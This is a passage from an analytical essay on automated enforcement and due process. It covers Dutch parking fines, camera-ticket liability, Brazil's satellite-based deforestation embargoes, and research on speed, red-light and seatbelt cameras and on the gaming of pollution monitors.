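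The result depends heavily on *L*, which the Court arguably misjudged in Eldridge's own case. It thought disabled workers were generally less desperate than people on welfare, who had won the right to a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed. Back payments don't undo such losses. The two sides also disagreed about how often officials were wrong, with figures ranging from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those appealed. Error figures for Dutch parking fines have the same ambiguity.

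### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, who co-wrote *The Automated Administrative State*, argued in an earlier article, *Technological Due Process* (2008), that automation undermines this way of weighing costs. A judge compares the cost of a safeguard with one person's stake, and so would refuse to have an expert examine the software behind an €80 fine for €20,000. But a fault in that software may have produced 5,000 wrong fines, worth €400,000, and the expert needs to find it only once.

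Citron therefore wanted some protections in place before any individual dispute. Under her proposal, agencies should publish their source code, test it on cases with known answers, and not automate decisions that call for discretion. The software should keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials who hear appeals should learn how such systems fail and explain in writing how much they relied on the computer.

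The log matters because an agency can't give reasons that nobody recorded. Hannah Lowe, the invented student in the Robodebt example, could do little with a letter saying she owed A$4,225. If the letter had said the agency divided her annual earnings by 26, she would have seen the mistake at once.

When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, surveyed nine municipalities in January 2025, none of their parking notices mentioned the scan car, and only one told drivers that they could see the photographs. A driver fined for parking on a street they have never visited needs those photographs before anything else. The authority suggests that a notice should give the time and place of the scan, explain how the municipality established that nobody had paid, and describe what the human reviewer did. It adds that saying only that an algorithm was involved explains too little,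 while a full technical description would be too long to be useful.

In the United States, too, people who receive camera tickets often have to find the error and gather the evidence themselves. Nott, in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, describes a Florida man cited for riding a scooter past a stopped school bus. He didn't own the scooter and had not been in the area, and the plate in the photograph was unclear. The authorities voided the citation after the case appeared in the news. Nott suggests that defence lawyers ask how the operator configured the system, whether its map of the lanes was right and what the human reviewer had checked. Few people will hire a lawyer to ask such questions about a small fine, which supports Citron's case for testing the system in advance.

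### Objecting to a Dutch parking fine

Dutch drivers who object to a fine often succeed, but success rates vary widely between cities. According to a survey by the broadcaster NOS, reported in LINDA., Utrecht and Rotterdam uphold 75 per cent of objections, Amsterdam 66 per cent and The Hague 37 per cent. The Hague may make fewer mistakes, or it may judge objections more strictly. Amsterdam sometimes cancels a fine even when the driver was at fault, for instance if they paid but typed in the wrong number plate, so a high success rate can reflect leniency as well as error.

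Six of the nine municipalities that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed outsource the handling of objections, and sometimes one company both issues the fines and decides the objections. The municipality remains legally responsible, and a driver who loses can go to court. The arrangement still looks poor if due process requires an impartial decision. The success rates of objections suggest that these companies don't routinely reject them, but a company that wants to keep its contract has little reason to report that its own fines are often wrong.

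In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities also expected drivers to pay while they waited for a decision on their objection, though a few have since changed this. Drivers had 14 to 30 days to pay, compared with eight weeks for a Dutch traffic fine. The terms differ because a parking fine is legally a tax assessment. The law treats it as late payment of money the driver already owed, so the 14-day minimum doesn't allow for the possibility that the driver owed nothing.

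The two largest cities in the survey issue the most fines per inhabitant and have the shortest terms, 14 and 17 days. The city with the 14-day term may clamp the car of a driver with more than five unpaid fines. The driver then has 24 hours to pay all the fines, plus €158 for removing the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. If the driver does not pay in time, the city tows the car and charges another €461. Six fines at the 2025 maximum of €78.80 come to €473, and with both charges the bill is almost €1,100.

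Under the *Mathews* test, these rules raise *L*. A wrong fine does little damage if the driver need not pay until somebody has considered the objection, but a poor household can lose its car if the city collects first. Suspending payment somewhat delays collection and probably attracts some hopeless objections, but it is far cheaper than holding a hearing before every fine.

### Fines that arrive together

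A driver finds a parking ticket left under the windscreen wiper the same day. Fines from a scan car, like those from phone cameras, can accumulate before the first notice arrives. If the city checks a street once a day and the letter takes a week, a driver with an expired permit can incur seven fines, or about €550, before learning of the first. The driver must then contest each fine separately, even if they all result from one mistake by the municipality.

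Digital post can make the delay worse. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an August 2025 NOS report that people who receive parking fines only through the government's online inbox are twice as likely to get a payment reminder. Many don't realise anything has arrived. The national ombudsman wants municipalities to send every parking fine on paper.

Western Australia's waivers for drivers caught repeatedly by its new cameras came only after the fines had arrived, and depended on a minister's goodwill. Some Dutch cities use automatic caps, which prevent fines from accumulating in the first place. These caps also let a deliberate offender park free for the rest of the capped period, but that advantage would be small if the cap lasted only until the first notice had time to arrive.

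### When the owner was not driving

A camera identifies a car, so the law needs a rule for deciding which person is liable. Some American cities hold owners liable for violations involving their cars, whoever was driving. Others penalise the driver but presume that the owner was driving unless the owner can show otherwise.

Chicago fined the owners of cars caught by its red-light cameras even if someone else was driving. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the $90 fines, reasoning that owners can be careful about who borrows their cars and can recover the money from the driver. St. Louis instead presumed that the owner was driving. In *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the city's red-light ordinance because it required owners to prove that they had not been driving. The court treated the offence as criminal in nature,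 so the prosecution had to prove guilt.

The outcome is odd, since Chicago's rule is harsher on innocent owners. An owner who could prove that a cousin was driving would escape the fine in St. Louis but still have to pay in Chicago. However, Chicago fined owners for the use of their cars, much as it would for a parking ticket, rather than accusing them of running a red light. This reasoning becomes less convincing as the penalty grows, and it would hardly justify taking away the owner's driving licence.

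Both approaches assume that the system has identified the right vehicle. An owner usually knows who borrowed the car, so it makes some sense to ask. The Florida man didn't know who was riding the scooter, because it wasn't his.

### Brazil's remote embargoes

Brazil's environmental agency, IBAMA, can stop production on a piece of land without visiting it. The national space research institute's DETER system processes satellite images every 15 days and sends IBAMA alerts, while its PRODES system maps cleared forest and supplies the yearly totals. IBAMA's staff compare each cleared patch with federal records of clearing permits, some states' records and a register in which landowners declare their holdings. If they find no permit, they issue an embargo.

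An embargo forbids productive use of the cleared land. Mongabay reports that banks then refuse to lend, and that slaughterhouses and grain traders may drop the farm as a supplier. The owner can appeal only after the embargo takes effect. The agency calls the embargo a precautionary measure, meaning an immediate restriction to prevent harm before anyone has decided on guilt.

IBAMA's director of environmental protection, Jair Schmitt, told Mongabay that the agency issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering about 500,000 hectares, and that it issues about half of them remotely. Another Mongabay report gives a total of 3,520 embargoes for deforestation across Brazil from January to September 2025, 60 per cent of them in the Amazon. At that rate, the Amazon would have about 2,800 in a full year, so Schmitt's figure may include other offences or reflect years with more embargoes.

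An IBAMA inspector in the field averages two embargoes a day, at about 50 reais per hectare. The agency can issue up to ten a day from a desk, at 3.54 reais per hectare. An average embargo of 125 hectares therefore costs roughly 440 reais from a desk, instead of 6,250 in the field. IBAMA has only 750 inspectors for the whole country, and some of them face armed resistance. In March 2025, about 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging in Amazonas state.

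#### What the 94.5 per cent measures

IBAMA defends its method in a technical note that the acting environment minister sent to the Senate (Franco (2026), in *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA*). The note gives PRODES an overall accuracy of 94.5 per cent, based on a study of one state, Mato Grosso, in 2014. According to the note, the system missed 7 per cent of clearing and wrongly included 1.5 per cent.

If 1.5 per cent of the mapped patches had not been cleared, about 30 of 2,000 remote embargoes a year would fall on uncleared land. This assumes that the results for Mato Grosso hold elsewhere and that errors are as common among embargoes as on the map. That is a low error rate, but the study tested only whether the satellites could recognise clearing. An embargo can also be wrong because the clearing was legal or because the agency drew the boundary in the wrong place.

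About 90 per cent of clearing in the Amazon is illegal, so IBAMA would be right nine times in ten even if it never looked for permits. If its permit check overlooked one valid permit in ten, about 1 per cent of embargoes on cleared land would be wrong. Nobody has published how often the check overlooks valid permits, and the 94.5 per cent figure does not measure this.

#### The landowners' case

Landowners mainly complain that they suffer the loss before they can be heard. At a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Subcomissão Temporária para acompanhar os embargos de terras por parte do Ibama* (2025), the chairman, Senator Jaime Bagattoli, said that many of them had learned of their embargo long after it began. IBAMA had announced embargoes in published lists instead of writing to each owner. He also said that farms of 100 hectares had lost the use of all their land because of an offence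 on five hectares, although the rules confine an embargo to the cleared patch.

The best evidence for these complaints comes from Altamira, in the state of Pará. In 2025 IBAMA published an edict that covered 544 areas and gave their occupants 30 days to leave. A federal judge suspended it, finding that the agency had not examined each owner's conduct or possible permits, and that some of the listed properties lay outside the patches on IBAMA's own map. The ruling left the agency free to issue new embargoes if it dealt with the owners individually and respected their right to a defence. A lawyer for a soya growers' association picked these passages of the ruling to read to the senators, so they favour his side, but a letter to each owner could have revealed mistakes of this kind.

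Getting an embargo lifted takes much longer than imposing one. The same lawyer described a case in Mato Grosso that had taken three years. Owners first need the authorities to approve their entry in the land register, and Bagattoli said that the authorities had finished analysing only 3 per cent of entries nationally. For owners waiting for approval, a temporary embargo can last as long as a punishment. Acre's environment department estimates that regularisation takes 30 to 45 days if all the paperwork is in order.

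#### The agency's case

IBAMA replies that an embargo stops the damage and lets the forest recover without punishing anyone. The agency decides on guilt and fines in later proceedings, where the owner has a full defence. The duty to restore cleared land attaches to the land, so it binds even an owner who inherited the damage. According to the technical note, destruction would spread faster than the state could intervene if inspectors had to identify every offender first.

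Some of the agency's other arguments are hard to reconcile with this. The technical note calls the economic effect of embargoes a legitimate disincentive to illegal activity. Wallace Lopes, of the environmental agents' association, told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5 per cent of the value of their fines, and that immediate measures are what really trouble them. If that is right, the embargo functions largely as a penalty, and the owner has a stronger claim to be heard before it takes effect. IBAMA also aimed to embargo 300,000 hectares in the Amazon and the Pantanal wetlands in 2025. A target in hectares gives officials a reason to prefer large embargoes, whether or not they are urgent.

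The argument from delay is strongest when an alert shows that clearing is under way, because two weeks' warning would let the owner finish it. The argument is weaker for a patch taken from the yearly PRODES map, where the trees may have come down months before. An embargo still prevents the owner from putting cattle on the land, but waiting another 15 days to impose it would usually make little difference.

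On invaded public land, there may be nobody to notify. The climate network Observatório do Clima stresses this problem because land grabbers in the Amazon often occupy public forest with no identified owner. A rule requiring a reply before any embargo would protect these land grabbers most, unless it made an exception for such land.

Sending a notice would keep the savings of remote enforcement, since a letter costs far less than a trip into the forest. The main drawback is delay. IBAMA could avoid much of it by immediately forbidding further clearing and use of the patch, while giving a registered owner two or three weeks to produce a permit before banks and buyers had to act. But since 1 April 2026, rural credit has depended on PRODES data as well as embargoes, so a farmer might lose a loan because of the map alone.

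### The 2026 bill

Only the lower chamber of Brazil's Congress, the Chamber of Deputies, has passed the bill against remote embargoes (bill 2564/2025). It did so on 20 May 2026 by a voice vote, without recording how each member voted. The bill's sponsor, Lúcio Mosquini, said he wanted landowners to receive notice before an embargo, according to Grecchi and Gonçalves's *PL restringe fiscalizações* (2026). Tarcísio Motta, who led a left-wing party in the Chamber, objected that the bill would stop urgent preventive measures from working.

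The approved version of the bill no longer expressly forbids remote embargoes, according to Observatório do Clima's *Riscos da ofensiva legislativa contra a proteção ambiental* (2026), which opposes the bill. It requires the agency to first notify the person concerned and allow a "reasonable" time for explanations and documents. Press reports therefore went too far in describing the bill as a ban on embargoes based only on satellite images, as did one Mongabay article in saying that "Congress" passed it. The bill also states that precautionary measures may not impose a penalty in advance, which Observatório do Clima fears would help landowners challenge the loss of credit and buyers.

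Marina Silva, a former environment minister, compared the bill to a rule that a radar speeding fine is valid only if an officer hands it to the driver in person. The comparison fits a ban better than the approved text, which requires a letter rather than a visit. It is also imperfect because a speeding fine doesn't stop the driver from working.

The bill reached the Senate on 9 June. On 10 August the Senate sent it to the justice committee, with the environment committee to follow, and on 18 August Senator Jaques Wagner became its rapporteur (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025*, 2026). At that point the Senate had not voted on the bill, and it was not law.

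A different bill, 6531/2025, addresses the slow process of lifting an embargo. Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026) reports that the Senate approved it on 2 September and sent it to the Chamber. When the agency fines landowners or embargoes their land, it would have to tell them that they can apply for a settlement. If it failed to answer an application within 60 days, economic penalties such as the block on credit would be suspended automatically until the case was settled.

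This keeps the embargo fast and limits what a wrongly embargoed farmer loses while waiting. But the deadline would help guilty owners just as much, and an agency with 750 inspectors could easily miss it. Landowners could make that more likely by all applying at once. A deadline that restored credit only to owners who had produced a permit, or evidence that the map was wrong, would be harder to exploit.

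## Deterrence, displacement and evasion

People adapt to automated enforcement, just as landowners adapt to an agency when they flood it with applications to make it miss a deadline. Some start obeying the rule, but others obey it only where or when they are monitored, a shift known as displacement. A driver can brake for a camera and speed up after it, and a factory can do its dirtiest work on days without monitoring. A rancher can clear forest in patches too small for a satellite survey to count. Obeying the rule can also cause a different kind of harm, as when a driver stops hard at a red light and is hit from behind. An enforcer who counts only recorded violations could mistake any of these problems for success.

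### Speed cameras

Most studies find fewer crashes near speed cameras. Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, reports that earlier studies found reductions of 11 to 51 per cent. Many of those studies had poor comparison groups or none, which probably exaggerated the effect, because authorities tend to install cameras after a run of crashes. Suppose a stretch of road averages six crashes a year but has ten in an unlucky year. The council installs a camera, and the next year there are six again. The camera would seem to have cut crashes by 40 per cent even if nobody slowed down.

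Tang used data on more than 2,500 fixed cameras in Great Britain and compared sites that already had a camera with sites that would get one later. Crashes within 500 metres fell by 17 to 39 per cent, depending on the method. But when Tang added comparison sites that qualified for a camera but had none, the estimated fall was 9 per cent.

The fall in crashes, injuries and deaths was largest beside the camera and disappeared beyond 700 metres. More than 1.5 kilometres away, all three rose slightly, perhaps because some drivers sped up again. Tang calls this evidence only suggestive, and the rise was small compared with the fall near the camera. British cameras are bright yellow, with warning signs ahead of them, so drivers know where to slow down.

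Tang estimates that 1,000 more cameras would prevent about 1,130 crashes and save 190 lives a year, with a net benefit of £21,000 per camera. Both the costs and the benefits look too high. The largest cost, £347,000 for drivers' lost time, counts the full 74 seconds a car takes to cover the kilometre around the camera, but slowing down adds only about 12 seconds. Correcting this lowers the cost to about £58,000. The estimate of lives saved uses only 426 of the 1,481 cameras behind the crash estimate, presumably because nobody died near the others in the years compared. The saving is closer to 55 lives per 1,000 cameras when averaged over all 1,481. With both corrections, each camera yields a net benefit of roughly £50,000 a year.

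New York City installed 2,000 speed cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023. In *Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025) used these differences in timing and data on 700,000 collisions to estimate the cameras' effect. They report that cameras reduced collisions by an average of 5 per cent a month, and by 30 per cent cumulatively over seven months. The 30 per cent figure is correct if collisions fell by a further 5 per cent each month, since 0.95 to the seventh power is 0.70. If collisions were 5 per cent below the expected level in an average month, the seven-month total was only 5 per cent lower.

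A separate study described in NYU Tandon's *Crash course* found 14 per cent fewer crashes and 75 per cent fewer speeding violations. The Rutgers-Newark School of Criminal Justice points out that the effect may differ elsewhere, because New York allows speed cameras only in school zones. Speed cameras very probably prevent crashes nearby, but the estimates differ too much to say whether a typical camera prevents one crash in ten or one in three.

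### Red-light cameras in Houston

Cameras can also stop a violation without making the road safer. A driver who sees the light turn yellow can carry on, which saves time but risks a collision with crossing traffic, or brake, which risks being hit from behind. With a red-light camera, carrying on also brings a nearly certain ticket, so some drivers brake when it would have been safer to continue.

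Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, studied what happened when Houston switched off its cameras at 66 junctions after voters narrowly banned them in a November 2010 referendum. Because the vote decided when the cameras went off, a run of good or bad years at particular junctions could not distort the result, as it can when a city installs cameras. Gallagher and Fisher used 12 years of police records to compare these junctions with similar ones in Houston that had no cameras.

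After the switch-off, angle crashes, in which cars on crossing roads collide, rose by 26 per cent, while all other crashes fell by 18 per cent. Angle crashes make up only about a third of the total at a typical junction, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. A junction that had 100 crashes with cameras, 33 of them angle crashes, would have about 42 angle crashes and 55 others without cameras, or 97 in all. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Gallagher and Fisher also found no evidence that the cameras had reduced injuries. A comparison with Dallas, which kept its cameras, confirmed the main results.

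Red-light cameras prevent many more violations than collisions, because most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the crossing traffic has started to move. Counting only violations would therefore have made the cameras look successful. Gallagher and Fisher cite observations at eight junctions elsewhere, where red-light running fell by 67 per cent after cameras were installed.

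In *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, an earlier analysis of Houston's cameras, Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein found almost 30 per cent fewer collisions at junctions with one camera. Gallagher and Fisher argue that estimates based on installation are often too high because cities choose junctions with many recent crashes. Their own design is less prone to this problem, which is a good reason to prefer their result. In *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras*, Morel (2020) reports that Gallagher would rather redesign junctions, for example as roundabouts, but accepts that cameras could help where angle crashes are frequent year after year.

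### Seatbelt fines in New South Wales

Cameras in New South Wales began checking seatbelts on 1 July 2024. In the following 12 months the state issued 132,755 seatbelt fines, up 2,357 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). That implies about 5,400 fines the year before. The increase shows how many offences the police had been missing, but not whether drivers changed their behaviour.

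The share of drivers fined is more informative. It fell from one in 735 in July 2024 to one in 1,712 in June 2025, according to the NSW Government's *A minister’s plea*. Shepparton News quotes an official figure of one in 1,300 vehicles for 2025 as a whole, so the June rate may have been unusually low. Even a rate of one in 1,300 suggests that many people started wearing their belts properly, at least within view of the cameras.

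Deaths are harder to interpret. In 2023, 36 people died on the state's roads while not wearing a seatbelt, according to the NSW Government's *Cameras to enforce seatbelt law from July 1*. The figure was 34 in 2024. The NSW Government's *Buckle up* reports 11 such deaths in roughly the first 200 days of 2025. At the previous rate, there would have been about 19. Chance alone would produce 11 or fewer deaths in about one in 30 such periods, so the fall may well be real. But the cameras are not the only possible cause, and a full-year total would be firmer evidence.

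The state's overall road toll can't settle the question, because even perfect seatbelt compliance would be hard to detect in it. The government says that a properly worn belt doubles the chance of surviving a crash. If all of the 35 or so people who die unbelted each year had worn one, perhaps 17 would have lived. That is 5 per cent of the toll, which rose by 23 per cent, to 358, in the 12 months before the cameras began checking seatbelts, according to CarExpert.

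The fines and the deaths also reflect different behaviour, since 88 per cent of the camera fines were for belts worn incorrectly, while the deaths were of people wearing no belt. Over five years, 85 per cent of unbelted deaths happened in regional areas, so the cameras' effect on deaths depends heavily on how often they are used on country roads.

### Cleaner air near the monitor

In China, the officials who enforce the law also have a reason to manipulate automated monitoring. The central government set air quality targets for cities and judged each city by the average reading of its monitoring stations. Between 2012 and 2014, it automated the stations in three waves, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the data. They could still improve the readings by cleaning the air around the stations.

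Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, checked for this using satellite estimates of fine particles, which cover places without a station. Before automation, pollution near the stations and pollution farther away had followed similar trends. After automation, pollution near the stations fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. The average for whole cities fell only slightly, by an amount chance could explain.

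A later summary, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), describes how officials did it. Yang and colleagues found 121 government documents from 72 cities that mentioned special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Within 3 kilometres of a station, satellites became 10.1 per cent less likely to detect heat from industry, relative to unmonitored areas. The air near the stations also became more humid, possibly because crews were spraying water to settle dust.

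The benefit shrank steadily with distance from the stations and approached zero beyond 120 kilometres. Large-scale relocation should have made some areas dirtier, so these results don't show that factories moved their smoke elsewhere. Officials seem mainly to have concentrated their efforts near the stations. People living there gained cleaner air, but the readings became a worse guide to the air everybody else was breathing. Stations are more common in richer, urban areas, so the benefits also went disproportionately to people who were already better off.

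Adding pollution monitors can extend their benefit to more places. In 2015 the government put 552 monitors in 177 cities that had never had one. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) used more than 55,000 local enforcement records and found that firms within 10 kilometres of a new monitor became 60 per cent more likely to face enforcement, compared with firms farther away in the same city. Local governments also directed more of their enforcement, and harsher penalties, at the heaviest polluters.

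La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reproduced the main results of the published version. In that version, being near a monitor raised a firm's chance of enforcement by 0.33 percentage points, which is large relative to the average of 0.46 percent, although enforcement remained rare.

Axbard and Deng estimated the effect on whole cities by comparing otherwise similar cities that received different numbers of monitors under rules based on population and area. Each extra monitor increased enforcement by about 20 per cent and reduced pollution across the city by about 3 per cent. This finding is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who measured what changed when a city's stations became automatic. Axbard and Deng measured the effect of adding one station in cities that typically had three. If officials clean up around each monitor, adding monitors will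 make more of the city cleaner.

The monitors appear to have worked by putting pressure on mayors. Axbard and Deng found evidence of an effect only where mayors had a realistic chance of promotion. The effect was also larger once independent companies, rather than local governments, ran the stations.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

The schedule for American air monitoring offered a similar opportunity for evasion. Many stations that measure particle pollution sample the air only every sixth day because each sample requires manual collection and laboratory work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year in advance. A county that exceeds the limits faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose federal highway money.

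Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of daily satellite data to study the air around monitoring stations that sampled every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on sampling days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent in counties where recent readings were close to the limit. There was no gap around stations that sampled every day, and the gap around six-day stations disappeared when they closed. No obvious natural or business cycle lasts six days, so the schedule itself is the most plausible explanation.

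Even a small gap can hide a violation. At the time, the limit for fine particles was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county's air contains 16 micrograms on ordinary days and 14.9, or 7 per cent less, on sampling days. Its official average is 14.9, so it complies, although its true average is 15.8. A gap that large would rarely last for three years, since Zou found it mainly when counties were in danger of exceeding the limit.

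Zou's results suggest that polluters emitted less on sampling days without emitting more on other days to compensate. Total pollution therefore fell slightly, as it did around the Chinese stations. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts, since cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue public air quality warnings on sampling days. These warnings ask residents to drive less or put off other polluting activities, which is legal and useful on any day. Some operators may go further and switch off the monitor, which Mu, Rubin and Zou suspect happened in 14 metropolitan areas (*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*).

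Daily sampling would remove the incentive. Zou cites EPA figures of about $41,000 a year for a station that samples daily and $21,000 for one that samples every six days. Upgrading roughly 600 stations would cost $12 million a year, on top of the $48 million already spent on the network.

### Clearing forest in Brazil

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. Satellite monitoring was part of a government plan that also included stronger enforcement, land planning and support for sustainable farming. Because these measures overlapped, the fall alone can't show how much the satellites contributed. Deforestation then began to rise. *Marked non-compliance with deforestation embargoes in the Brazilian Amazon* (da Silva, Vieira and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of federal inspectors fell by 43 per cent between 2010 and 2019.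 Satellites continued to map the clearing throughout this period, which suggests that detection has little effect if few penalties follow.

*Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon* (Subtil, 2026) reports that satellite alerts for forest clearing in the Amazon covered 2,874 square kilometres between August 2025 and July 2026, 36 per cent less than in the previous 12 months. That is the lowest August-to-July figure since the series began in 2016. The official total comes from the yearly PRODES survey, not from these alerts.

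Mato Grosso, a Brazilian state that contains both Amazon forest and part of the Cerrado savanna, may show some displacement. Alerts fell by 49 per cent, or about 800 square kilometres, in its Amazon portion and rose by 40.5 per cent, or about 160 square kilometres, in its Cerrado portion. If the whole increase came from people who would otherwise have cleared Amazon forest, displacement accounts for about a fifth of the decline. The true share could be much lower, because crop prices, weather and local politics also affect where people clear land.

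#### Patches too small to count

PRODES counts a cleared patch only if it is larger than 6.25 hectares. A rancher who wants 60 hectares of pasture could cut ten patches of six hectares, and none of them would appear in the official total. If many ranchers did this, recorded deforestation would fall even though the forest was disappearing as fast as before. Splitting up the clearing only makes it harder to detect. Fines are set per hectare, so it doesn't reduce the penalty for a rancher who is caught.

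Forest cleared in scattered patches too small to trigger an alert is awkward to fence and graze, and if the rancher later joins the patches, they become large enough to trigger one. An agency could make this tactic less attractive by using sharper images and adding up all the clearing on a property over several years. But smaller patches are harder to distinguish from shadows or natural gaps in the trees, so a lower threshold would probably produce more false alerts.

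#### After the embargo

Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether forest recovers on embargoed land. They sampled 1,289 of the 6,972 embargoes imposed between 2008 and 2017 and examined satellite images to see how the land was being used between 2017 and 2019. Forest was growing back on only 13.1 per cent of the plots, while 80.9 per cent were pasture and 6 per cent were cropland.

They blame a lack of follow-up, since inspectors seldom return to embargoed land. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to stop the damage immediately. Landowners who obey lose the use of their land, while those who ignore the embargo can keep grazing cattle at little risk of a further fine.

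The study doesn't rule out an effect from embargoes, because it had no comparison group of illegally cleared plots without an embargo, where even less forest might have recovered. The loss of loans and buyers may also discourage neighbours from clearing more forest, even if the embargoed plot remains pasture. But forest recovered about as rarely on plots embargoed before 2010 as on those embargoed later, even though the older plots had had more time.

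Adding embargoed plots to the satellite monitoring system, as Da Silva and colleagues suggest, could be a cheap remedy. IBAMA's staff could then check old embargoes from their desks, using the same kind of images they use for new ones.

### Ships that stop transmitting

Many fishing boats carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position, and enforcers can use the signals to detect boats in closed waters. A crew that wants to fish there can switch the transmitter off. But a gap in the signal doesn't prove illegal fishing, since equipment fails and crews may be hiding from pirates or competitors.

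In a hypothetical example, 1,000 boats pass a marine reserve and 50 of them fish in it illegally. Forty of the 50 switch off their transmitters, and 30 of the other 950 lose their signal for innocent reasons. Of the 70 boats whose signals disappeared, 57 per cent fished illegally. That is ample reason to inspect their catch in port but not enough to justify automatic fines, which would penalise 30 innocent crews. Satellite radar can detect ships that aren't transmitting, but it doesn't identify them by name.

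### When partial coverage still helps

Displacement doesn't make enforcement useless unless the harm that moves is at least as great as the harm prevented. Let *c* be the share of all harm that occurs where the machines are watching, and *r* the share of that harm they prevent there. Let *m* be the share of the prevented violations that reappear elsewhere, and *h* the harm done by each of these relative to the original. The overall reduction in harm is

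*c* × *r* × (1 − *m* × *h*).

Suppose that cameras cover roads with 20 per cent of a region's crashes and prevent 30 per cent of the crashes there.

| Share displaced (*m*) | Relative harm (*h*) | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% less |
| Half | 1 | 3% less |
| Half | 2 | No change |
| Half | 3 | 3% more |

If half the violations move and do the same harm elsewhere, half the benefit remains. The benefit disappears if the moved violations do twice as much harm, for instance because drivers avoid a motorway camera by taking a narrow road through a village. In Houston, each angle crash that the cameras prevented came with slightly more than one crash of another kind, so the share of violations that moved (*m*) multiplied by their relative harm (*h*) was around 1 or a little above.

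An enforcer can estimate *r* from records near the machines, but it needs data from places the machines don't monitor to estimate *m* and *h*. Satellites supplied such data for air pollution. For roads, Tang used police crash records, which cover the whole country. An agency that keeps only its own machines' records can't distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

A small reduction in total harm may not justify the programme's costs, including its wrongful fines. But protecting one place can be the programme's purpose. Parents who ask for a camera outside a school may reasonably accept some extra speeding on an empty road two kilometres away.

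### Random and hidden checks

People can avoid a machine only if they know where or when it operates. Suppose a city has one camera and ten dangerous streets, and the fine is €200. If the camera stays on one street, a driver can expect to pay €200 for speeding there and nothing for speeding on the other nine. If the city moves the camera secretly and at random, the expected fine is €20 on every street.

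Whether random checks or a fixed camera works better depends on how much drivers want to speed. A driver who values speeding at €5 would slow down on all ten streets under random checks, but only on the camera's street if the camera is fixed. A driver who values it at €50 would ignore the random checks and slow down only for the fixed camera. Random checks are therefore good at preventing casual violations over a wide area, while a visible camera is better for protecting one very dangerous spot. Under random checks, raising the fine to €600 would deter both drivers on all ten streets, but anyone fined by mistake would also pay much more.

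Random dates have a clearer advantage for measuring pollution. A county that doesn't know the sampling days can't clean up only for those days, so even one sample every six days gives a fair estimate of average pollution. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer. Stations with automatic equipment could presumably pick random dates at little expense, but they may as well sample every day.

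In late 2020 New South Wales announced that it would remove the warning signs ahead of its mobile speed cameras and make the camera cars less conspicuous. According to CarExpert, it also increased the cameras' operating time from 7,000 to 21,000 hours a month. The signs returned in April 2022, and from February 2023 operators could no longer hide their vehicles, following complaints from the public. Because the state made the cameras less conspicuous and increased their hours at the same time, a change in crashes could not have shown which measure mattered.

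Average-speed cameras enforce the limit over a longer stretch of road without being hidden. They time a car between two points, so drivers can't evade them by braking for the camera and speeding up afterwards, though they can still take another route. New South Wales included these cameras for light vehicles in an October 2026 plan to halve road deaths in five years (Edwards, 2026, *Regional roads, e-bikes and speed cameras targeted in plan to halve road deaths*).

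Governments could also use random selection to find out whether their cameras work. A state with 50 suitable sites and money for 25 cameras could draw the first 25 sites by lot and equip the rest a year later. Any large difference in crashes between the two groups during that year would probably be due to the cameras, because a run of bad luck would no longer influence which sites came first. Counting crashes on the surrounding roads would also reveal any displacement. Some dangerous sites would have to wait a year for a camera, but the state could afford only 25 at first however it chose the sites.

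## Who controls the enforcer

A state that ran a randomized test of its cameras would have to accept the result, and some of the people involved might prefer not to know it. Enforcer capture means that people with a stake in an enforcer's results control or influence it, which can happen even if its machines are perfectly accurate. The people it polices want it to find less, those who earn money from penalties want it to punish more, and those in power may want to choose whom it pursues.

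### Automating China's air monitors

Before China automated its air monitoring, city environmental bureaus collected the readings that the central government used to judge their leaders. The central government did not check the figures, so a bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

The stations kept the same instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), but automation changed who saw the readings first. The stations now sent them to the central government in real time, and software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

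Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured how reported pollution figures changed when 654 stations switched to automation. They used regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the readings before a station's switch and another to the readings afterwards, then measures the gap between the two on the day of the switch. Traffic, industry and weather all affect pollution, but there is no reason for them to change suddenly on that particular day, so a jump in the reported figures is likely caused by a change in the reporting.

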